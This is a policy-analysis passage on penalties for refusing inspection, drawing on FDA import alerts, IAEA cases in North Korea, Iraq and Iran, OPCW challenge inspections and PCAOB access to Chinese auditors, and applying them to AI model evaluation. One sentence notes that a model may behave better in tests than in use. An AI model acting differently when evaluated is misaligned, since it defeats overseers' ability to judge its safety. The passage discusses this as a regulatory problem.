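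The guidance still leaves a lot to FDA's judgement. It doesn't specify how long a company may keep inspectors waiting in a conference room or take to produce records. A company that misjudges these limits risks having everything the factory makes deemed adulterated, so a cautious company will probably comply even with questionable requests. The main legal check on FDA is that it must inspect at reasonable times, within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner.

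### What happens to a foreign factory that refuses

In 2018 FDA planned to inspect a Chinese laboratory from 29 November to 4 December, but the laboratory wrote to FDA's China office refusing the inspection, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. FDA invoked section 501(j). The laboratory tested ingredients for several generic drug applications, so its refusal could also cause problems for companies that had not refused an inspection.

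Once the FDA puts a firm on the alert's "Red List", officers at the border may detain its shipments without examining them. The listing applies to the firm rather than to a suspect batch. In the 2019 list, the entry for one food company in Anhui covered baby food, chewing gum and insect jerky, whether or not the company had ever made them.

The detentions should continue until FDA completes an inspection. A report by a private inspector doesn't get a firm off the list, though FDA may use it to decide which firms to inspect first. After the inspection, the firm has to show that it has resolved the refusal. If the inspectors find poor manufacturing, FDA can move the firm to Import Alert 66-40, which covers drug makers that fall below manufacturing standards, and its shipments remain subject to detention.

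A factory therefore gains little by refusing an inspection it might fail. In the earlier notation, the penalty for failing, F, roughly equals the penalty for refusing, R, so the condition for submitting becomes c < (1 − p)R. FDA's *FY2025 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* puts 18% of that year's inspections in the worst of three grades. Even if every such grade led to an import alert, a factory with an average chance of failing would do better to submit unless the inspection cost it more than 82% of the value of its access to the US market. The factories with the most reason to refuse are those almost certain to fail and those that sell very little to the United States.

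In fiscal year 2023, FDA added 93 companies to its quality-related import alerts. Of these, 48 had refused to respond to a request for records, which FDA can make before or instead of an inspection. Another 24 sent records that revealed serious deficiencies. Hand sanitizer makers accounted for 31 of these 72 cases. Many such firms had registered during the pandemic and left when demand fell, so some of those that ignored FDA's requests may simply have lost interest in the American market.

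On the other hand, FDA had good reason to distrust hand sanitizer manufacturers in general. It tested products from 196 American manufacturers that had registered during the pandemic, and 71.6% of them had products that broke the rules. If new foreign manufacturers had a similar violation rate, FDA could justify stopping untested sanitizer even if a refusal were no evidence of a bad product.

Chinese companies dominated the refusal list at a time when only six of them were on it, according to FDAnews' *Three Chinese Drugmakers Added to Import Alert Lists*. Yet the Chinese sites that FDA inspected in fiscal 2025 did better than average, with only 8% in the worst grade. Perhaps the worst sites refuse inspection, as unravelling would predict. But FDA doesn't choose sites at random, and it may have picked better factories in China than elsewhere.

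It is harder to tell how many refusers change their minds. FDA's 2023 report counts firms added to the alerts but not firms removed. The length of the lists doesn't help much either. FDA's *Import Alert 99-32* grew from 47 printed pages in April 2017 to 137 in September 2019, but a single firm can fill several pages. The device list names six firms, four of which were added between 2013 and 2015. Those four evidently preferred a decade of exclusion to an inspection, or no longer had anything to export. Firms that gave in quickly are no longer on the list, so it can't show how often the rule works.

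### An FDA for AI

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" usually mean approval before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* quotes the remark, opposes the idea, and describes the White House chief of staff's response as a subtle retreat from it.

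Supporters argue that requiring approval makes companies produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute also contends that large technology firms treat fines as a routine expense, whereas no drug company can ignore a bar on sales. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes an older weak penalty, the $20 fine Clark Stanley received in 1916 after government chemists found that his snake-oil liniment was mostly mineral oil.

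*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against FDA-style approval for AI by pointing to patients who died waiting for drugs. According to the essay, the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europeans could get it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. Officials err towards delay because they get blamed for harmful drugs but not for deaths caused by late ones. The essay also predicts that approval would favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and suggests that requiring a licence for software that produces speech could violate the First Amendment.

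Its comparison of timescales is weaker. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months before an AI model becomes obsolete, but the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials. Carpenter and Ezell say the main cost of approval comes from the required experiments, not from the FDA's decision. How long approval would delay an AI model depends mainly on which tests the regulator demanded, and many AI tests take days or weeks.

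The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also rejects an FDA for AI but regards the White House's informal vetting of models as worse. It argues that FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, while AI companies face unpublished standards and have no clear route of appeal. This comparison weakens the case against formal approval wherever officials already block releases by other means.

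Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI has the features that make drug approval workable, and find several missing or incomplete.

| What approval relies on | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | The molecule in the trial is the molecule in the pharmacy | Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which changes its risks |
| Known harms to measure | Doctors know how to detect liver damage and estimate its probability | Some harms have no agreed probability, and nobody may have imagined others |
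| Visible testing | Companies register trials with FDA and run them with hospitals and outside scientists | Developers keep much of their testing private and document it inconsistently |
| Visible development | Insurers and prescribers make secret sales difficult | A small laboratory could go unnoticed, though large training runs need conspicuous data centres |
| Little danger before release | A failed drug sits on a shelf | Thieves could copy an unreleased model |

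The lack of agreed endpoints is probably the hardest of these problems. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures, such as survival or a fall in blood pressure, and companies and the FDA can agree on it before the trial begins. A general-purpose model has no single outcome to measure. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

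Approval is easier when a product has a fixed purpose. By May 2024, the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI (*Certified Safe*, 2024). Software that looks for tumours in scans has one purpose, and doctors can check its answers against biopsies. *Certified Safe* still favours seriously considering approval for frontier models, but recommends putting several other measures in place first. Carpenter and Ezell don't consider the obstacles permanent either, and expect better evaluations and experience with other AI rules to remove some of them.

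A rule like section 501(j) would need less, because an authority can establish that a developer turned evaluators away even if no one has agreed how safe a model must be. Inspectors would still need to know what to look for, but they could begin with records of the developer's own tests and its security, much as FDA examines manufacturing practice. FDA warns that an inspection grade is "not a direct measure" of whether a drug meets its specifications. A rule tied to the developer would also cover each new version of a model, so the lack of a fixed product would matter less. But one refusal could block many harmless models, just as a refusal in Anhui blocked every kind of food.

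The complaint about delay is also weaker against such a rule, provided that evaluators are available when a developer agrees to be evaluated. Travel restrictions kept FDA inspectors out of China for almost all of fiscal 2023, and the inspectors reached 6% of the Chinese sites in the agency's catalogue. A listed factory that agreed to an inspection that year could have waited many months for the one it needed to get its goods released. A wait that long would amount to a ban for an AI model that customers will replace within a year.

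## What happened when states refused arms inspectors?

When a foreign factory refuses an FDA inspection, the FDA can stop its goods at the American border. Arms inspectors work in countries whose governments have agreed by treaty to admit them, and if a government later refuses, only other governments can penalise it. Governments' responses to such refusals have ranged from a request to reconsider to an invasion.

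Most of the cases involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, to confirm that no nuclear material has gone into a weapons programme.

### Who decides what a refusal means

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the International Atomic Energy Agency's template for safeguards agreements, says the agency's governing board may act if the agency cannot confirm that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The agency doesn't have to show that the state is building a bomb. A state that keeps inspectors out makes verification impossible, so this provision works much like a rule that treats refusal as grounds for action. The board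 must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not the board's finding that the agency cannot verify where its material went.

| Step | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The agency's inspectors | Tell the Director General about any non-compliance |
| Referral | The Director General | Send the report to the Board, or ask the state for a special inspection |
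| Finding | The Board of Governors: 35 states, by a majority of those present and voting | Find non-compliance, call on the state to correct it, suspend technical assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council |
| Penalty | The Security Council: 15 states, with nine votes needed and a veto for each of the five permanent members | Make demands, impose sanctions or authorise force |

A special inspection takes place outside the normal schedule and can include places the state never declared. The agency may ask for one if it considers the state's information inadequate. The agency needs the state's agreement, but if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to admit inspectors without delay.

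The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the agency's statute uses the word "shall" for each step. The steps are therefore automatic on paper, but in practice the Board decides what counts as non-compliance and how long to wait before reporting it. Its members are governments, which vote with their allies and rivals in mind. By 2022 there had been only six cases of safeguards non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

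### North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. But samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex indicated several rounds of separation over different years. North Korea therefore probably had more plutonium than it admitted, though the samples couldn't show whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like storage sites for undeclared waste from plutonium separation, and North Korea had apparently tried to disguise them.

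Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both places on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to nuclear work. On 25 February the Board gave it a month to comply. Fifteen days later North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council passed Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed a stronger resolution, abstained.

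North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect, but still didn't admit inspectors to the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past plutonium production, and the US government considered bombing Yongbyon. Instead the two countries signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement put off the special inspection until a large part of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far.

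The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. It carried out five more tests by 2017. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the first test.

The agency's suspicion was well founded and rested mainly on samples that had already contradicted North Korea's declaration. The refusal made an innocent explanation less likely, but the agency lacked a penalty for refusing. R, the term used earlier for what a state loses by refusing, was close to zero in 1993 and arguably negative by late 1994, when North Korea got fuel oil and the promise of reactors without having allowed the inspection.

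The Agreed Framework still kept North Korea's reactor shut for eight years. An inspection might have shown how much plutonium the country had made, but it would not have stopped the reactor from making more.

### Iraq

Before 1991, Iraq accepted IAEA inspections at its declared sites while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions were to stay in place until inspectors confirmed that it had.

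Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to photograph trucks carrying nuclear equipment. In September guards held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors wouldn't give back documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. It also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991 and didn't keep good records, which later made it very hard to prove that the weapons were gone. Cooperation broke down completely in 1998. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and the disarmament inspections stopped for almost four years.

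The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and set a timetable:

- Iraq had seven days to confirm that it would comply.
- It had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes.
- Inspectors had to resume work within 45 days, and report to the Council 60 days after that.

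False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach". The resolution also cited earlier warnings to Iraq of "serious consequences". Iraq had to account for everything it had once possessed, so it could be in breach even if inspectors found no hidden weapons.

Iraq had to give a complete account of its weapons as well as admit inspectors. A complete account is harder to provide than access, because inspectors can't tell a true statement that nothing is left from a false one unless records support it. Iraq's declaration ran to about 12,000 pages but resolved few of the old questions. Blix, who now led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq still didn't seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February he mentioned 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that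 Iraq hadn't accounted for, and warned, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

By then Iraq was letting the inspectors in. Blix's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November and March. They found no stockpiles, but they found missiles that could fly farther than the rules allowed. Iraq began destroying these under supervision. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 7 March Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March.

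After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials, including Saddam Hussein. In its main report, published in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in 2003 and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions.

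The group's explanation for Iraq's behaviour centred on Iran. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988 and had helped deter the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He wanted the UN to believe that he had disarmed, so that sanctions would end, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have the weapons, and he never reconciled the two aims. The group also concluded that he hoped to resume weapons work after sanctions ended, which gave him a reason to protect his scientists' knowledge. His bluff misled even his own senior officers, who, according to the report, were dismayed when he told them in December 2002 that they had no such weapons to use.

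*Misreading Intentions* (2006) later examined the CIA's own mistake. The agency's analysts had seen Iraqi officials hiding things and assumed they were hiding weapons. Often the officials were protecting the regime's security or covering up earlier lies. Iraq's admissions in 1995 had also convinced analysts that it would confess only when caught, so they gave little weight to its later, truer statements.

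Iraq is the clearest false positive among these cases, although it had lied for years and some of its missiles broke the rules. The mistake was to infer stockpiles from obstruction that had other causes. The disclosure models described earlier mostly assume that an owner wants to look as good as possible to a single audience, but Saddam had two audiences and wanted one of them to believe he had stockpiles. An AI developer could face a milder version of this conflict if it wanted regulators to see its model as harmless and investors to see it as extraordinarily powerful.

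North Korea and Iraq both behaved as if they had something to hide, but the physical evidence differed. In North Korea, the inspectors' measurements contradicted the government's account before its first refusal. In Iraq, hundreds of inspections in 2002 and 2003 turned up no weapons stockpiles, and the case for their existence depended on gaps in old records and on secret intelligence that proved wrong. An authority should give a refusal more weight when other measurements also suggest a violation, and should keep revising its view if inspectors later get in and find nothing.

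### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, gives member states no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, any member state may request one at any place in another member state, declared or not, to settle a question about possible non-compliance.

A request for a challenge inspection goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries it out. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. An IAEA special inspection of an unwilling state needs the backing of a majority of the Board, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead unless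 a very large majority objects, so a few powerful allies can't block it.

Once the inspectors arrive in the country, its government can negotiate the site's boundary but must let them inside within 108 hours. In the meantime, they can watch vehicles leaving the site. Inside, the two sides negotiate access under rules called managed access. The government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned substances are present. It may also let inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If it gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

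Managed access came out of the negotiations for the convention. In 1984, the United States proposed short-notice inspections anywhere. American officials became more cautious after the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, because they then had to think seriously about Soviet inspectors visiting their own secret sites. British officials ran practice inspections at military facilities to find out what an inspector needed to see and what they could safely conceal. The IAEA's 1972 template was a modest precedent, as it lets a state show inspectors especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to Vienna. The agency adopted managed access more fully in the Additional Protocol of 1997, a stronger inspection agreement. The IAEA explains that it developed the protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and events in North Korea showed that checking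 declared material was not enough. Evaluators of AI models have begun to borrow managed access.

No state has requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about the suspect site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The Executive Council can also examine whether the state abused the right to request one, and may make it pay some of the cost. The OPCW has instead relied on less confrontational methods. In Syria, for example, it investigated reports of chemical attacks through a fact-finding mission that the government had agreed to receive.

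The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred cheating, but nobody can tell, because no state has requested one. This history suggests a weakness in any inspection that begins with an accusation. Each year without a request makes the first one a more dramatic step. A regulator that tests every comparable product on a schedule avoids this problem, because a request doesn't imply that the owner is under suspicion.

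### Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran had given no credible explanation since 2019. The agency believed these sites belonged to a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s. The Board also could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It listed the explanations, information and access that would settle the matter, and postponed its report to the Security Council. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported.

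Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* quotes Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, arguing that Iran, if not stopped, could make a weapon "in a very short time". The United States carried out its own strikes on 21 June. The Board's resolution had not authorised either attack.

The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended the inspections that kept track of its uranium. Only days earlier, inspectors had checked more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA. If Iran enriched that stockpile further, to the weapons-grade level of about 90%, it could supply material for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors had also planned to visit a newly announced enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. They still don't know its exact location, the Associated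 Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By the end of June, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). The Board passed another resolution that month urging Iran to comply fully, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, Reuters reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran gave the agency no access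 to any declared nuclear facility over the following summer, the British diplomat Farrey complained on behalf of four Western governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). New sanctions are unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto them. Britain, France and Germany had already restored older UN sanctions in September 2025, using a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal.

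Since the report, Iran has allowed one inspection, at the undamaged Bushehr power station in mid-September. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them. He described the refusal as a wartime security measure, not an attempt at secrecy, according to *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026).

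Iran has given other reasons for refusing inspections. In November it told the agency that talks couldn't resume while the American president was threatening further strikes. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential information. Its president has offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This offer suggests that Iran also regards access as something to bargain with. The four Western governments reply that no technical or nuclear safety problem keeps inspectors away. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the fear that an inspection could help someone choose the next target.

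Iran's refusal since June 2025 is weaker evidence of a plan to build a bomb than its earlier refusal, which left traces of uranium unexplained. A government that has seen its sites bombed has reason to conceal what survived, whether or not it wants a bomb. But the possible danger has grown, since nobody outside Iran has verified the location of the enriched uranium for almost a year and a half. In March 2026, Grossi said he had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb but couldn't give an assurance that its programme was entirely peaceful, according to Deccan Chronicle's *No Evidence of Iran Building Nuclear Bomb, Says IAEA*.

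### What a deadline can do

Iraq admitted inspectors 19 days after Resolution 1441, while American troops gathered nearby. In 1993, North Korea was given a month to admit inspectors and announced about halfway through that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments probably acted differently because of what they expected to happen when the deadline expired, rather than because of its length. The Security Council had not agreed on any penalty for North Korea, and China was unlikely to accept one.

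The Board tried waiting with Iran, postponing its report at successive meetings for 15 months. The sponsors of the September resolution argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that this patience had brought no improvement. Pressure hadn't brought any either, since the resolution of November 2025 caused the agency to lose its agreement on the bombed sites. Syria kept the agency waiting even longer. According to Farrey's *Syria* (2026), the country's new government has taken significant steps to resolve safeguards questions that had been open for 15 years, but only after the Assad regime fell.

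Resolution 1441 set deadlines for Iraq's weapons declaration and the inspectors' return, but not for the end of their work. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, wanted months, while the American and British governments had troops waiting in the desert and argued that Iraq was cooperating only because of them. A better resolution would have specified in advance how long the inspectors had, what they needed to establish, and what would happen if they found nothing.

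### When the penalty is force

Unlike a mistaken import ban, which ends when the factory admits inspectors, a mistaken invasion cannot be undone. Iraq Body Count, a project that records deaths reported in the Iraq war and its aftermath, has documented more than 100,000 civilians killed by violence. In the earlier formula for how much evidence a restriction needs, c/(c + L), deaths on this scale make c enormous. If a mistaken war would do as much harm as the danger it was meant to remove, war is the better choice only when the probability of danger exceeds 50%, assuming the only alternative is to do nothing. In March 2003 the alternative was a few more months of inspections, which could have corrected the mistake with much less harm.

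Force can also destroy the information that would have settled the question. Before June 2025 the IAEA knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, but couldn't explain old traces of uranium at a few sites. After the strikes it no longer knew where the highly enriched uranium was. Someone who believed that Iran was about to build a weapon might accept that loss in return for the damage to its enrichment plants, but accepting it is harder to defend on Grossi's account of the evidence.

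A penalty for refusing inspectors works only if admitting them is a way to avoid it. A government that expects an attack whether or not it admits inspectors has little reason to admit them, and may fear that they will make the attack easier. In April 2003, as American troops were entering Baghdad, North Korea's foreign ministry argued that Iraq's decision to let inspectors disarm it had helped to bring on the war instead of preventing it.

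## Did the threat of exclusion from financial markets open company records?

Since 1933, US securities law has allowed the government to withdraw a company's permission to sell new shares if the company keeps examiners away from its books. In 2020 Congress extended this approach to companies whose auditors American inspectors could not examine because a foreign government objected. China had kept those inspectors out for years, and in 2022 it let them in.

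### Stopping a share offering

Before a company offers shares to the American public, it normally has to file a registration statement describing its business and finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can halt the sale by suspending the statement with a stop order. Section 8(d) of the Securities Act allows this if the statement appears false or incomplete. Section 8(e) lets the SEC investigate by demanding books and papers, questioning people under oath and requiring a certified balance sheet. If the company or its underwriter (the bank that sells the shares) obstructs the examination or won't cooperate, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* makes that conduct "proper ground" for a stop order too.

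The SEC doesn't have to show fraud, and from an investor's point of view it shouldn't need to, because someone buying shares in a new company relies almost entirely on what the company has written about itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stop order would cost an honest company $2 million in delay and that a fraud would cost the buyers $80 million. By the earlier formula, c/(c + L), stopping the sale is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 2.4%. A refusal to open the books could easily raise the probability that far, even if most companies that refuse are honest. An honest company can also end the delay by cooperating.

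One objection is that investors could just pay less for shares in a company that refuses to open its records. But an honest company would then sell its shares for less than they are worth, while a fraudulent one would gladly accept the lower price.

A company could also avoid examination by withdrawing its registration. In *Jones v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an issuer's withdrawal of his registration statement before it took effect ended both the stop-order proceeding and the SEC's power to enforce its subpoena. The Court saw nobody who needed protection because no investor yet held the securities. The *Michigan Law Review* note *Administrative Law* describes a later case in which the public already owned shares of the same class. There, the SEC refused to let the company withdraw, and the court upheld the stop order. A company that refuses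 an examination can therefore avoid it more easily before its product reaches the public than afterwards.

### When a government does the refusing

Section 8(e) assumes that the company controls its own books, but Chinese companies listed in New York often did not control whether American inspectors could see theirs. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, the record of what the auditor checked and how. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities would not let it inspect those in mainland China. According to The Accountant's *The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, they regarded inspection by a foreign agency as a violation of national sovereignty.

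In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. The Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act the next month, and it became law that December. No member of either chamber voted against it, as Davis Polk's *SEC finalizes rules* notes. Under U.S. Congress' *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020), exclusion takes several steps:

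1. The PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". It can make one finding for a whole jurisdiction if the position applies generally, according to the PCAOB rule quoted in Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*.
2. The SEC identifies each listed company that uses one of the affected firms for its audit report.
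3. The company has to submit documents showing that no government body in that jurisdiction owns or controls it. A foreign company must also disclose any government shareholding and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on its board.
4. After three consecutive years of this, the SEC "shall" ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter.
5. The ban ends when the company hires an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If the company later has even one more year with an uninspectable auditor, the ban returns for at least five years.

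None of these steps requires any finding about the company's accounts, so a company would lose its listing even if it proved that its books were accurate. The penalty fell on companies and their shareholders, although it was a government that refused inspection. The same mismatch arises when a government blocks AI testing.

Companies had some room to act. BeiGene, a cancer-drug developer and one of the first five companies the SEC named in March 2022, switched to Ernst & Young's American firm in Boston. This was practical for a company with large operations outside China. A company with all its staff, customers and bank accounts in China would have found it much harder, because a foreign auditor would still have needed Chinese colleagues and Chinese permission to take records abroad.

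### From the finding to the inspections

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB found that it could not completely inspect or investigate audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Fifteen of these firms had signed audit reports over the previous 13-month reporting period for 191 companies, with a combined worldwide market value of about $1.9 trillion (PCAOB, 2021). Other counts of the companies at risk ranged from about 170, in South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection*, to about 200, in Mayer Brown's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Audit Firms* (2022).

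Under the three-year period, the SEC could not have imposed a ban before 2024. But in 2021 the Senate passed a bill to shorten the period to two years, which would have allowed a ban as early as 2023. China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022.

The PCAOB then tested whether the agreement gave it access in practice. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out three conditions. Its staff had to be able to choose which firms and audits to inspect and which suspected violations to investigate without Chinese input, see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and question anyone involved in an audit.

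The PCAOB chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It deliberately picked the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November. The team was over twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer. It began with five audits and added three more as it learned about the firms' other work. To check whether it could take documents away, it asked for one batch halfway through and another at the end, and received both on time.

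About ten Chinese officials also joined the inspection, according to *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection* (Xie, Zhu and Li, 2022). Their presence could have discouraged audit staff from speaking freely, but the PCAOB reported that it got every document and interview it requested, with nothing redacted.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong, so the SEC never had to impose a ban. Later that month, after the inspectors had gained access, Congress cut the period of obstruction allowed before a ban to two years. The shorter period therefore applies to any future obstruction, although the prospect of it may have helped secure access in 2022.

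### What the inspectors found

PCAOB chair Erica Williams warned that the decision was not "a clean bill of health" for Chinese audit firms (PCAOB, 2022). The inspection reports, released in May 2023, concentrated on what the PCAOB calls Part I.A deficiencies, in which its staff believe that an auditor signed off without enough evidence (Thomson Reuters, *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems*). The American figures below come from Flook (2026), *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

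| Firm | Year of inspection | Audits with Part I.A deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen | 2022 | 100% (4 of 4) |
| PwC Hong Kong | 2022 | 75% (3 of 4) |
| US Big Four, combined | 2023 | 26% |
| US Big Four, combined | 2025 | 8% |
| BDO USA | 2025 | 34% |
| Grant Thornton (US) | 2025 | 33% |

The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, even though the sample is only eight audits. If each audit had independently had a 26% chance of a deficiency, the chance of seven or more in eight would have been about one in 2,000. How the PCAOB chose the audits matters more. It looks for risky and complex work, and in this case it also sought out audits that China had withheld.

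A deficiency also means only that an auditor failed to check something properly. It doesn't show fraud, and the company's figures may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the auditors' trade body, notes that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts.

China's refusal is best judged by comparing its audits with those in other countries that the PCAOB was inspecting for the first time. The PCAOB described the Chinese results as consistent with these in both the type and the number of problems. The audits were poor, but apparently no worse than those in places whose governments had cooperated. If so, inspectors could have learned little from the refusal about the quality of Chinese auditors that they couldn't have guessed from the auditors' inexperience with American inspections. The refusal reflected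 Beijing's views about sovereignty and secrecy more than anything the auditors knew about their own work.

With access, the inspectors still found serious misconduct. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three firms and four people a total of $7.9 million. One of the firms, Haoxin, took over the audit of Gridsum and issued a clean opinion a day after Gridsum dismissed its previous auditor, relying mainly on that auditor's draft papers, according to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, for violations in its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, as Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported.

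Inspections of auditors may also help the auditors' clients. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, cited two academic papers in his September 2025 speech *Financial Statement Auditors*. Lamoreaux (2016) found better audits where the PCAOB had access, even in countries with a good regulator of their own. Shroff (2020) found that the PCAOB's foreign inspections made it easier for the inspected firms' clients to raise money. These findings fit the theory of unravelling, in which companies with good accounts gain when outsiders can check those accounts.

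### The companies that left

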